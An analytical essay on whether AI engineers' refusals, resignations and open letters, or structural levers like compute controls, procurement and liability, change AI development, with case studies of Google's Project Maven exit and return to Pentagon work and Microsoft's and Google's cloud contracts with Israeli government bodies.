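# Do engineers' refusals or structural levers shape AI development?

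## How to tell whether an act changed the course of AI

A handful of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Since 2018, some of their employees, and some at the large technology firms that sell AI and cloud services to governments, have tried to change what their employers build and whom they build it for. They have turned down assignments, resigned and signed open letters. Over the same period, governments, customers and courts have put pressure on the companies through controls on chips and models, conditions on purchases, and lawsuits.

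It is hard to tell from the order of events whether an act changed the course of AI. A company that drops a project after a protest may have planned to drop it anyway, and a competitor may continue the work. Judging the act's influence requires estimating its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

### What employees can do, and what binds a company from outside

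Refusal means declining a particular piece of work while keeping the job. People can refuse alone or with others, openly or quietly. Staff of Google DeepMind in Britain who voted to unionise in 2026 wanted an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that they were also considering "research strikes", withholding work likely to improve Google's main products while still turning in minor updates. A resignation ends the job. An open letter is a public demand that many people sign, usually while staying in their posts.

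The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for such choices in 1970. Exit is leaving an organisation that has gone wrong, and voice is protesting from within to try to fix it. Refusals and open letters are forms of voice. Managers have more reason to listen to people who could easily leave, but once the unhappiest have left, fewer remain to object. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is the attachment that makes people try voice first. Exit and voice overlap in practice, as when a researcher resigns and publishes the reasons. A non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids talking about the employer's business, may prevent a researcher who resigns from doing this.

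A structural lever is a rule, market condition or legal exposure that constrains a company regardless of who works there. The main ones in AI are control of compute, procurement and liability.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Training a frontier model requires chips, which are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. A government that controls the chips can see who is building large systems, steer capacity towards some uses and cut off a developer that breaks the rules, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

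Procurement is government purchasing and the conditions that come with it. It influences a company because rejecting those conditions would mean losing revenue. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reports that the Defense Department buys more technology than any other part of the US government, so its terms can become de facto rules well outside military systems.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It affects a company through lawsuits and through what its managers expect future lawsuits to cost. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether a company should pay for any harm its AI agents cause, which lawyers call strict liability, or only when it failed to take reasonable precautions. How strongly liability affects companies depends on how that dispute is resolved.

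The counterfactual test applies to structural levers as much as to resignations, because structural levers can also fail. Sastry and colleagues list diversion and evasion among the weaknesses of chip controls. Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, pointed out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that contracts bind only the parties who signed them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argued that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, even though society relies on those developers to find them.

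### Replaceability

For an employee who withholds work, that test depends mostly on replaceability, meaning how quickly and how well others take over the work. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient who saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. Similarly, the effect of withholding labour is the difference between the work the employee would have done and the work others do instead.

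Suppose an engineer supplies 1% of a project's output and leaves. After three months the company fills the post with someone 90% as good. Over 24 months the project goes without her whole contribution for three months, and without a tenth of it for the other 21:

1% × (3/24 + 21/24 × 10%) = 1% × 0.2125 ≈ 0.21%

If nobody had taken over, the loss would have been the full 1%. The company has recovered nearly four fifths of what she withheld, and if output accumulates at a steady rate, her departure has delayed a two-year project by about a day and a half. In general, when someone who supplies a share *s* of the output leaves a gap of *d* months in a period of *T* months and is replaced by a successor of relative quality *q*, the loss is *s* × (*d*/*T* + (1 − *d*/*T*) × (1 − *q*)).

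The result is sensitive to *q*, which can exceed 1. If the engineer's successor were about 14% more productive than she was, the loss would disappear. MacAskill discusses such a case, invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which George, who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job at a factory that makes them and learns that the next candidate would pursue the work with far more zeal. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to decline, because the job would violate his deepest commitments. The arithmetic measures only a refusal's effect on a project, so it doesn't settle whether refusing is right.

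The replaceability argument is also easy to overuse. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours popularised it and then, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), apologised for having sometimes presented it too simply. An employer sometimes finds no suitable substitute at the same salary, and the best candidate may be much better than the next. Each replacement also opens a gap elsewhere, which may in turn be filled by someone who leaves another gap. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had called this the iteration effect. It matters a good deal for AI, because a replacement hired from another frontier company leaves the field as a whole one engineer short until someone joins from outside it, such as from banking software.

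### When many leave, and when a rival steps in

If twenty such engineers left in the same week and their skills were scarce, each would be harder to replace than the first, because the company would have to fill twenty posts at once from a small pool. If the search took a year and the newcomers were 70% as good, the loss would be 20% × (12/24 + 12/24 × 30%), or 13% of two years' output. That is about three times the 4.25% the company would lose if it could replace each engineer as easily as the first.

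Those inputs are invented, but there is evidence for the shape. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger and Heining (2022) compared about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker died unexpectedly with similar firms that had no death. The remaining workers' pay rose and they became more likely to stay, which would be hard to explain if employers could easily hire an equivalent from outside. From these responses, Jäger and Heining estimated that replacing a worker costs roughly two years of that worker's salary, whereas surveys of hiring and training costs usually find about one month's pay. The cost of each extra hire rose with the number of hires, and replacement cost more for specialised skills and in thin local labour markets. However, these firms had fewer than 30 employees. A company with thousands of engineers can move people between teams, so the two-year estimate does not apply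 to it directly.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, used the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany and wartime bombing to compare the effects of losing people and losing facilities. Losing 10% of human capital cut scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the damage persisted. Losing 10% of physical capital cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, and output recovered. Losing star scientists was especially harmful because they attract other successful scientists. Departures may do similar harm at AI companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that they interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain, but it also describes companies competing for the same small circle of people. A star who moves from one frontier company to another hurts the first company but may not slow the field.

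When a company gives up a whole contract, the same formula has to be applied separately to the company and the customer. The company loses all the work. The customer's loss depends on how soon a rival starts and how good it is. If a competitor starts three months later and is 90% as good, the customer loses about 21% of two years' work; if an equally good competitor signs the same day, the customer loses almost nothing. The second case is realistic. Tillipman recounts that in February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the defence secretary had announced Anthropic's exclusion. The new supplier may also accept terms that the old one rejected, leaving the customer less constrained than before. Lovely replies that the rival's employees have leverage too, and that a refusal at one company gives them a precedent. That is plausible, but it makes the effect of a refusal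 depend on whether it spreads.

### Information and attention

Engineers can also affect AI development by disclosing information, which doesn't depend on how hard they are to replace at work. An engineer whose job anyone could do may still be the only person able to tell outsiders what a company is doing, and a successor cannot take the information back. 80,000 Hours made a related point that journalists who write about neglected issues are hard to replace, because their stories would otherwise probably go unwritten. At Google, workers first leaked word of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, and signed their open letter after the press reports, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. The effect of a leak or disclosure depends on whether the facts would have come out anyway, how much later, and whether with documents or only as rumour.

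The other route is to change what politicians and executives discuss. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices. By the replaceability formula, one researcher leaving a large company has almost no effect. Yet Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credited his resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety, and several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed his warning. This kind of effect is the hardest to attribute to one person, because public attention has many causes and a resignation may make the news because people were already ready to hear it. Discussion also does not necessarily lead to action.

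### Belfield's account of researchers' power

The best-known attempt to explain why AI employees' protests succeed, Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), predates the current generation of chatbots. It surveyed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and the bargaining power that comes from high demand for scarce talent.

The first half of the argument is that AI researchers form an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and a common policy project, as nuclear strategists did before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. AI researchers went to the same few conferences, published on the same free sites and could organise quickly. In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott all work with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres,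 which was collaborating with an arms company, would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said clearly that it would not work on such weapons.

The second half is about bargaining power, which a side has when a breakdown in talks would hurt the other side and it could withstand the breakdown itself. Companies needed specialists they could not easily replace. Estimates of the world's AI talent ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Some were also willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. Firms such as Google, which depend on public goodwill, had more to fear from a scandal than firms like Palantir, which sell to a few large clients. Belfield listed weak unionisation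 and non-disclosure agreements as factors that weakened the specialists' position.

Belfield also described staff as a "veto player", someone who must agree before anything can change. Managers and the US government had thought they could settle military AI between themselves, but employees turned out to be a third party. The veto claim is the weakest part of the analysis, because employees can veto what their own company does but can't block the work across the field unless no other capable company will do it.

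Belfield expected most of these conditions to continue, but was unsure whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand and whether the community would stay cohesive. Universities were training more specialists, a larger workforce might share less of a culture, and a shift towards routine implementation work might reduce the need for rare skills. Five years on, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) still relied on the same two factors. By then, top talent had become even scarcer, with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, as Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). Curi also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give a pro-AI political group another $25 million after researchers openly criticised the group. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation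 towards working with state lawmakers.

That seems to support Belfield's theory, but Curi's sources offered another explanation, that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to scrutiny of safety incidents, and wanted to shape rules they now thought inevitable. OpenAI also fired three employees that week for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, so scarcity did not protect everyone. Brookings had noted that executives control the budgets and that others, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign. Lovely expects the leverage to disappear if AI systems learn to do AI research themselves, since companies could then replace their scarcest staff with chips.

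The theory can be tested against cases. It predicts that protests work best where staff agree with one another and the company cannot easily do without them, and less well as either condition weakens. If outcomes instead depend on the government's demands or competitors' readiness to step in, whatever the staff do, then the staff do not hold the power.

### Questions for each case

1. What did people demand? A company that lets one contract lapse has fully met a demand to drop that contract, and has hardly begun to meet a demand for a permanent ban on military work.
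2. What did the company do? A cancelled contract or a changed product counts for more than a statement of principles, and dismissals of protesters count too.
3. What did the rest of the field do? Competitors may have copied the concession, ignored it or taken over the work.
4. How long did the change last? Some concessions outlive the executives who made them, and others go when the next large contract comes up.
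5. What else could explain the outcome? The company may have had a commercial reason, a court case or an election on its mind, or a decision already under way before anyone objected. Comparison helps here: if a similar company made the same change while its own staff stayed quiet, the protest probably explains little.

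## Google and Project Maven, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google gave up its contract for Project Maven after thousands of its employees objected. Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in video from military drones. The employees' protest is probably the best known by people who build AI, and enough time has passed to see what became of the programme and Google's promises.

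### The contract and the 2018 protest

Bob Work, then the deputy defence secretary, started Maven with a memo dated 26 April 2017. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the situation on the ground had often changed by the time someone had gone through a recording. C4ISRNet's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* describes a solution in which developers train an algorithm to recognise objects, the software highlights what it finds in the footage, and a human analyst reviews the results. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, expected analysts to get through two or three times as much material in the same time. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

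Cukor wanted Google above all other suppliers. He first tried two of its research labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, without success, Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Manson is a journalist who published a history of the project in 2026. Cukor then went to Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. He hoped Google would supply both the recognition algorithms and a map display that Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war".

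Google won work on Project Maven in September 2017 and tried to hide its role by going through another contractor, ECS Federal of Virginia. The Intercept and Gizmodo revealed the arrangement in March 2018. Executives played down the contract to staff, saying it was worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. That was roughly 40 times the contract's initial rate of $6 million a year ($9 million over 18 months).

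Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to demand that he cancel Maven, and that he publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 people signed the letter, a dozen resigned, and more than 1,000 academics supported them with a separate petition. Google replied that the contract was only a test, that it covered unclassified images, and that the software was for "non-offensive uses only".

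On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told her staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in March 2019. The decision is hard to explain without the protest, because Google had commercial reasons to renew. Executives saw Maven as a source of revenue and a way into other defence contracts.

The second demand was less successful. The AI principles that Pichai published on 7 June ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Under them, Google would keep working with governments and militaries in other ways. C4ISRNet pointed out that only the ban on weapons was firm, since the rest depended on how Google interpreted international law. It isn't clear that the principles would have excluded Maven itself, because the same software can find a truck in drone footage whether the analyst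 is protecting a patrol or preparing a targeted killing.

### Who took over the work

Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out, which gave the Pentagon about nine months to find a replacement. In March 2019 The Intercept obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president at Google, told colleagues that another technology company, which he didn't name, would take over. The new supplier would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service, and Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved this arrangement.

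Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, recounts that the Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, with a different company maintaining them. The protest had not stopped this use, but an acquisition did in early 2020, when Apple bought the company and ended its Maven work. The Pentagon was also free to develop the software further itself, because Google had built it on TensorFlow, a software library that anyone may use and modify.

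The display went to Palantir, a data analysis company. When Google pulled out, Cukor called Palantir and asked to visit. Over six months, Palantir built a pilot in competition with other firms, and the pilot became the Maven Smart System, the platform the US military uses today. Cukor had worked with Palantir's software in Afghanistan in 2011, and Manson believes he always expected Palantir to win. The company needed the business because its relationship with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down. One member of the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life".

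Companies other than Palantir were also available to replace Google. More than 100 had sent people to an industry event about Maven in October 2017, and Kraus writes that Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place. Anticipating this, the Tech Workers Coalition circulated a petition in April 2018 that asked Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to refuse the work if Google dropped it. By that summer the petition had about 300 signatures, compared with some 4,000 for the letter inside Google.

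The programme grew steadily after that. In 2018 the military was using Maven at more than 60 sites. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Palantir's system for targeting, and from 2022 the corps used it to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, up to 267 a day. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). NATO bought its own version in spring 2025.

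The most recent figures come from *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the system's contract to more than $1 billion. About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A further expansion of licences took effect on 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account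 access* (Vincent, 2026).

These sums are only a partial measure, because the programme's budget is classified. *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026) describes another large commitment, but Maven is only one of Palantir's Pentagon projects. Still, if the $1 billion ceiling applies to the five-year contract of 2024, it averages more than $200 million a year, close to what Google once hoped to earn.

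The Pentagon lost little when Google left. In the replaceability formula, the gap in maintaining the algorithms was short or nonexistent, and the successor started with Google's code. The display took longer, but Google had only begun to build one.

One member of the Maven team thinks the loss was much greater. During the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. He wrote on LinkedIn that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. If he is right, the protest had a large and terrible effect. Some delay is plausible, and Kraus calls Google's exit a major setback, but linking it to the ten deaths takes several guesses. The strike came more than two years after Google's contract ended, and Maven had no part in it. The early software was also poor. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the first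 version because they found it useless, and even after it improved, more than half its detections were wrong.

### Google's return to military work

Google never gave up military customers altogether. In the same email of March 2019, Walker listed cybersecurity, search and rescue, training and health care as military work Google was still exploring. In 2021 Google signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that in May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, or 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts.

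On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By December the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all its personnel that runs on Google's Gemini models. In March 2026 Google added Gemini agents for the Pentagon's three million people, though only on unclassified networks.

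By then the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful purpose" clauses, which let a government customer use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. In late April Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks under those terms.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that under Google's contract with the Pentagon, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts said this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove any safety filter in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. He and others thought the terms were weaker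 than OpenAI's, at least judging by the parts OpenAI had published.

Nearly 600 employees signed a letter to Pichai opposing the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called its terms "Shameful".

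The resignations came over the following months. Turner left on 9 June. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director quit the same month over the military contracts. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on routing power through electricity grids, took sick leave and holiday from the day after the announcement and formally resigned in October. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said she objected to what Google was already doing for the US and Israeli militaries, whereas most of that autumn's departures from AI companies were over fears about future AI. DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions. They wanted an end to all use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*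 (2026). None of this had reversed the deal by early November.

### Turner's attempt to stop the deal

Turner planned his campaign around how replaceable people were. In Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he expected Google to shrug off the loss of 100 ordinary research engineers and to have prepared for petitions and sit-ins. A few people were much harder to replace. The most valuable was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought Pichai would have to listen if Dean threatened to resign.

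He gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition addressed to Dean, and arranged for several senior employees to back Dean if he confronted Pichai. He also wrote a 25-page counterproposal so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. Its contract language would forbid autonomous targeting without human control but allow uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would also appoint a body to review contracts. Management could overrule the body, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI employees.

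Dean broke publicly with Google's silence by signing a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. He did not take up the proposed review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to two senior policy staff. They referred Turner to their subordinates and never gave him an assessment. Meanwhile, senior managers had been assuring him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" contract. He learned from a group chat at 11:45 at night that it had signed one.

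It is unclear whether the plan failed because even Dean lacked the power to stop the deal or because he never used it. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, reasoning that a threat would have won at least one binding restriction in the contract. Turner is a disappointed organiser, and he declines to say what the two discussed over lunch. Dean left in August to found a startup with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), but Turner says there is no public evidence that the contract was the reason. The episode is therefore weak evidence for or against Belfield's claim that scarce talent has bargaining power. It does show that few of the people with the scarcest skills were willing to use that power on this issue, even among those who had signed a pledge.

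### Why the second protest failed

Google could point to its competitors OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all accepted similar terms. But the Pentagon had other suppliers in 2018 too, so willing rivals alone can't explain why Google decided differently in 2026. Google's position had changed. In 2018 it was unusual in doing military AI work, and leaving meant giving up a small contract and some hope of a bigger one. By 2026, refusing would have set it apart from its competitors, just after the government had punished Anthropic for refusing.

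Google's deal also drew less anger because it came later. OpenAI had faced a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation over its deal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google's terms were apparently weaker but attracted less attention. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that they thought the company was hoping people had moved on.

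Staff had also lost leverage inside Google. Laura Nolan, who resigned from the company over Maven, blamed layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry, and companies' belief that AI may replace engineers. She added that technology workers had never been well organised because employers had treated them well. Layoffs make it riskier for an ordinary engineer to sign a letter, but this applies less to senior AI researchers, whom companies were still competing to hire.

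Nolan also said that Google had learned from Maven how to make organising harder. It closed many internal mailing lists and shut down its internal social network. Nolan left years ago, but people who were at Google in 2026 describe something similar. The anonymous researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one, and that some hadn't heard of the letter either. Turner understood that the company disapproved of organising through large internal channels, so he posted messages about the Pentagon in a discussion channel, noted who responded with a heart, and approached those people privately. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), Liguori said that when she shared news articles about Project Nimbus internally, posts containing the word "genocide" disappeared for breaking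 a rule against "aggressive language".

Google did make a concession on the lifetime non-disparagement agreements its employees had signed. Liguori spoke to the press in defiance of hers. In early November 2026 an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise the company. This may make it easier for outsiders to learn what Google is doing, but it did not change the Pentagon contract.

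Opinion had shifted as well. Manson thinks the war in Ukraine was one turning point, because the military could argue internally that Maven had proved useful there. She also says that many companies put government work in separate units and told staff who disliked it to work elsewhere. That satisfies some objectors without changing the contract, and it divides the staff, which on Belfield's account weakens a protest.

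There are too few protests to tell how much each of these changes contributed. The letter of May 2024 helps a little because it came before the government had punished any AI company for refusing its terms, and nine months later Google dropped the pledge the signatories wanted it to honour. Pressure from the Pentagon probably made the 2026 protest harder to win, but employees' influence over military work had already declined by then.

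### Did the 2018 protest still matter?

The best evidence that the protest affected Google is the company's conduct in the years that followed. The weapons pledge stood for more than six and a half years. In 2018 Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract, a decision Turner attributes to the principles. Beatrice Nolan writes that the protest left the company wary of defence projects generally. Microsoft and Amazon, meanwhile, took on Maven work. The comparison with those companies is rough, but it suggests the protest kept Google out of some military business for several years.

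The effect lasted into 2026. Turner quotes a New York Times report from that March in which two people familiar with the discussions said some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. The brief that Dean and other Google employees signed for Anthropic made those officials more worried that Google might back out again. A protest can evidently make a supplier look unreliable for years, but in this case the reluctance did not last, as Google signed less than six weeks after the report appeared.

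It is much harder to show that other companies copied the norm. Within weeks of Google's announcement, Amazon employees wrote to their chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to criticise the sale of facial recognition to governments, and later that year Google DeepMind and its founders signed the pledge against autonomous weapons. But some of this caution was older than the protest. The agreement under which DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 barred military use of its technology, according to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Anthropic's limits in 2026 covered the same two subjects as Google's old principles, weapons and surveillance, but anyone worried about military AI might choose those without copying Google. None of the companies whose restraint would have slowed Maven held back.

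The protest may even have helped make Maven what it is. Palantir got the central role in the programme because Google gave it up, and the work revived a company more committed to military customers than Google was. A hesitant Google might have built a more limited system, or its staff might have forced it out later, when replacing it would have been harder. Cukor might also have turned to Palantir anyway, since he already admired its software.

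Soon after Google's role in Maven became national news, the Pentagon also exempted the project from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests, according to Kraus. The public learned about Maven through the 2018 leak, but for years afterwards outsiders were less able to find out how it was developing.

Google has kept some of its caution. In 2026 it stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. Turner welcomes this but sees a limit to such reviews. Reviewers can reject an obvious weapons project at the bidding stage, but under the April contract the Pentagon can decide later what to use Gemini for, without having to tell the reviewers.

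## Microsoft, Google and Israeli government contracts

Cloud contracts raise the same difficulty as Google's 2026 deal with the Pentagon, because customers decide how to use the service after buying it. Cloud providers rent out storage, computing power and AI tools such as transcription and translation, and they usually don't look at what customers store. Workers at Google and Microsoft campaigned against selling these services to the Israeli state, and both companies fired protesters. Google kept its contract, while Microsoft cut off some services to one intelligence unit.

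### Project Nimbus and the 2024 dismissals

Google and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, signed the $1.2 billion Project Nimbus contract in 2021 to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to public bodies there. Breese reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has said that the work is not aimed at sensitive or classified military uses, but this statement describes the contract's purpose and doesn't prohibit the customer from any use.

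The No Tech for Apartheid campaign, which includes workers at both companies, began in opposition to Nimbus. On 16 April 2024 protesters held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, bringing the total to about 50 by the campaign's count. The campaign said some of them had been bystanders, while Google said it had confirmed that each had taken part in the disruption.

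The contract and the objections to it both continued. In spring 2026 the digital rights group EFF wrote that Google and Amazon had been less responsive to such criticism than Microsoft. Israelnetz's *Google und Israel* (2026) describes American graduates walking out of a speech by Pichai in protest at Google's ties to Israel. Liguori, the engineer who left DeepMind that October, called her work on electricity grids "building the nice face of the devil", because her colleagues talked about AI's benefits and never mentioned Nimbus.

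### The campaign at Microsoft

Microsoft had separate contracts with the Israeli military. A group of current and former employees called No Azure for Apartheid, after Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, demanded that the company end all of them. One of the group's organisers said in Democracy Now!'s *After Protests, Microsoft Cuts Off Israel’s Access to Cloud Services* (2025) that more than 2,100 workers had signed its petition. That was under 1% of the workforce.

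In October 2024 Microsoft fired two employees hours after an unauthorised vigil they had organised for Palestinians killed in Gaza (O'Brien, *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*, 2024). Workers said it fired more people after a protest at its anniversary event in April 2025 (Fortune, *Microsoft workers say they’ve been fired after 50th anniversary protest over Israel*, 2025). In August 2025 seven current and former employees held a sit-in at the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. LeadDev's *Why did Microsoft just fire employee protesters?* (2025) reports that the company then fired four employees who had protested on its premises.

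In February 2025 the Associated Press used internal Microsoft data to show that the Israeli military's use of the company's products rose sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The AP also reported that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance, then checked this material against its own AI systems for choosing airstrike targets.

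Microsoft responded with an internal review and hired an outside firm to help establish the facts. After interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The company acknowledged it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

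### The leak of August 2025

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. They drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it had labelled suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a customised, segregated area within Azure where the unit could keep the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit aimed to store "a million calls an hour".

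By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and had known nothing about surveillance of civilians. But on 15 August it announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the report had raised "additional and precise allegations". It added its standard terms of service prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

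The reviewers examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, emails and internal messages. They did not open the ministry's files because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They found that the ministry had used both Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's account.

### What Microsoft cut off

Smith told staff on 25 September 2025, in an email titled *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the defence ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith didn't name the unit, but *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) identified it as Unit 8200. The article described this as the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

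The rest of the relationship stayed in place. Microsoft still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure storage and AI services such as translation, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. It also still helps defend Israel against cyberattacks. The military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* reports that Microsoft wouldn't say how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of those.

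Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. Davies and Abraham's sources said that the unit appeared to have taken them out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, about six weeks before the cut-off, and planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. According to Berger's *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (2025), Israeli officials also told the press that the unit had backed up its data and that the military's operations had suffered no damage.

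Those officials had reason to play down the loss. A Microsoft team had worked with the unit daily to build the system, and The Guardian alleged that Microsoft had supplied Israeli intelligence units with about 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war. Rebuilding on another company's cloud must have taken time and money. But the unit seems to have gone without storage only briefly or not at all, so the loss probably had little effect on the surveillance.

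Hossam Nasr, one of the organisers Microsoft fired in 2024, thought Israel was using the Nimbus contract to move the data to Amazon. If so, Unit 8200 had moved its data from Microsoft, which could cut off its service, to Amazon, which had promised not to.

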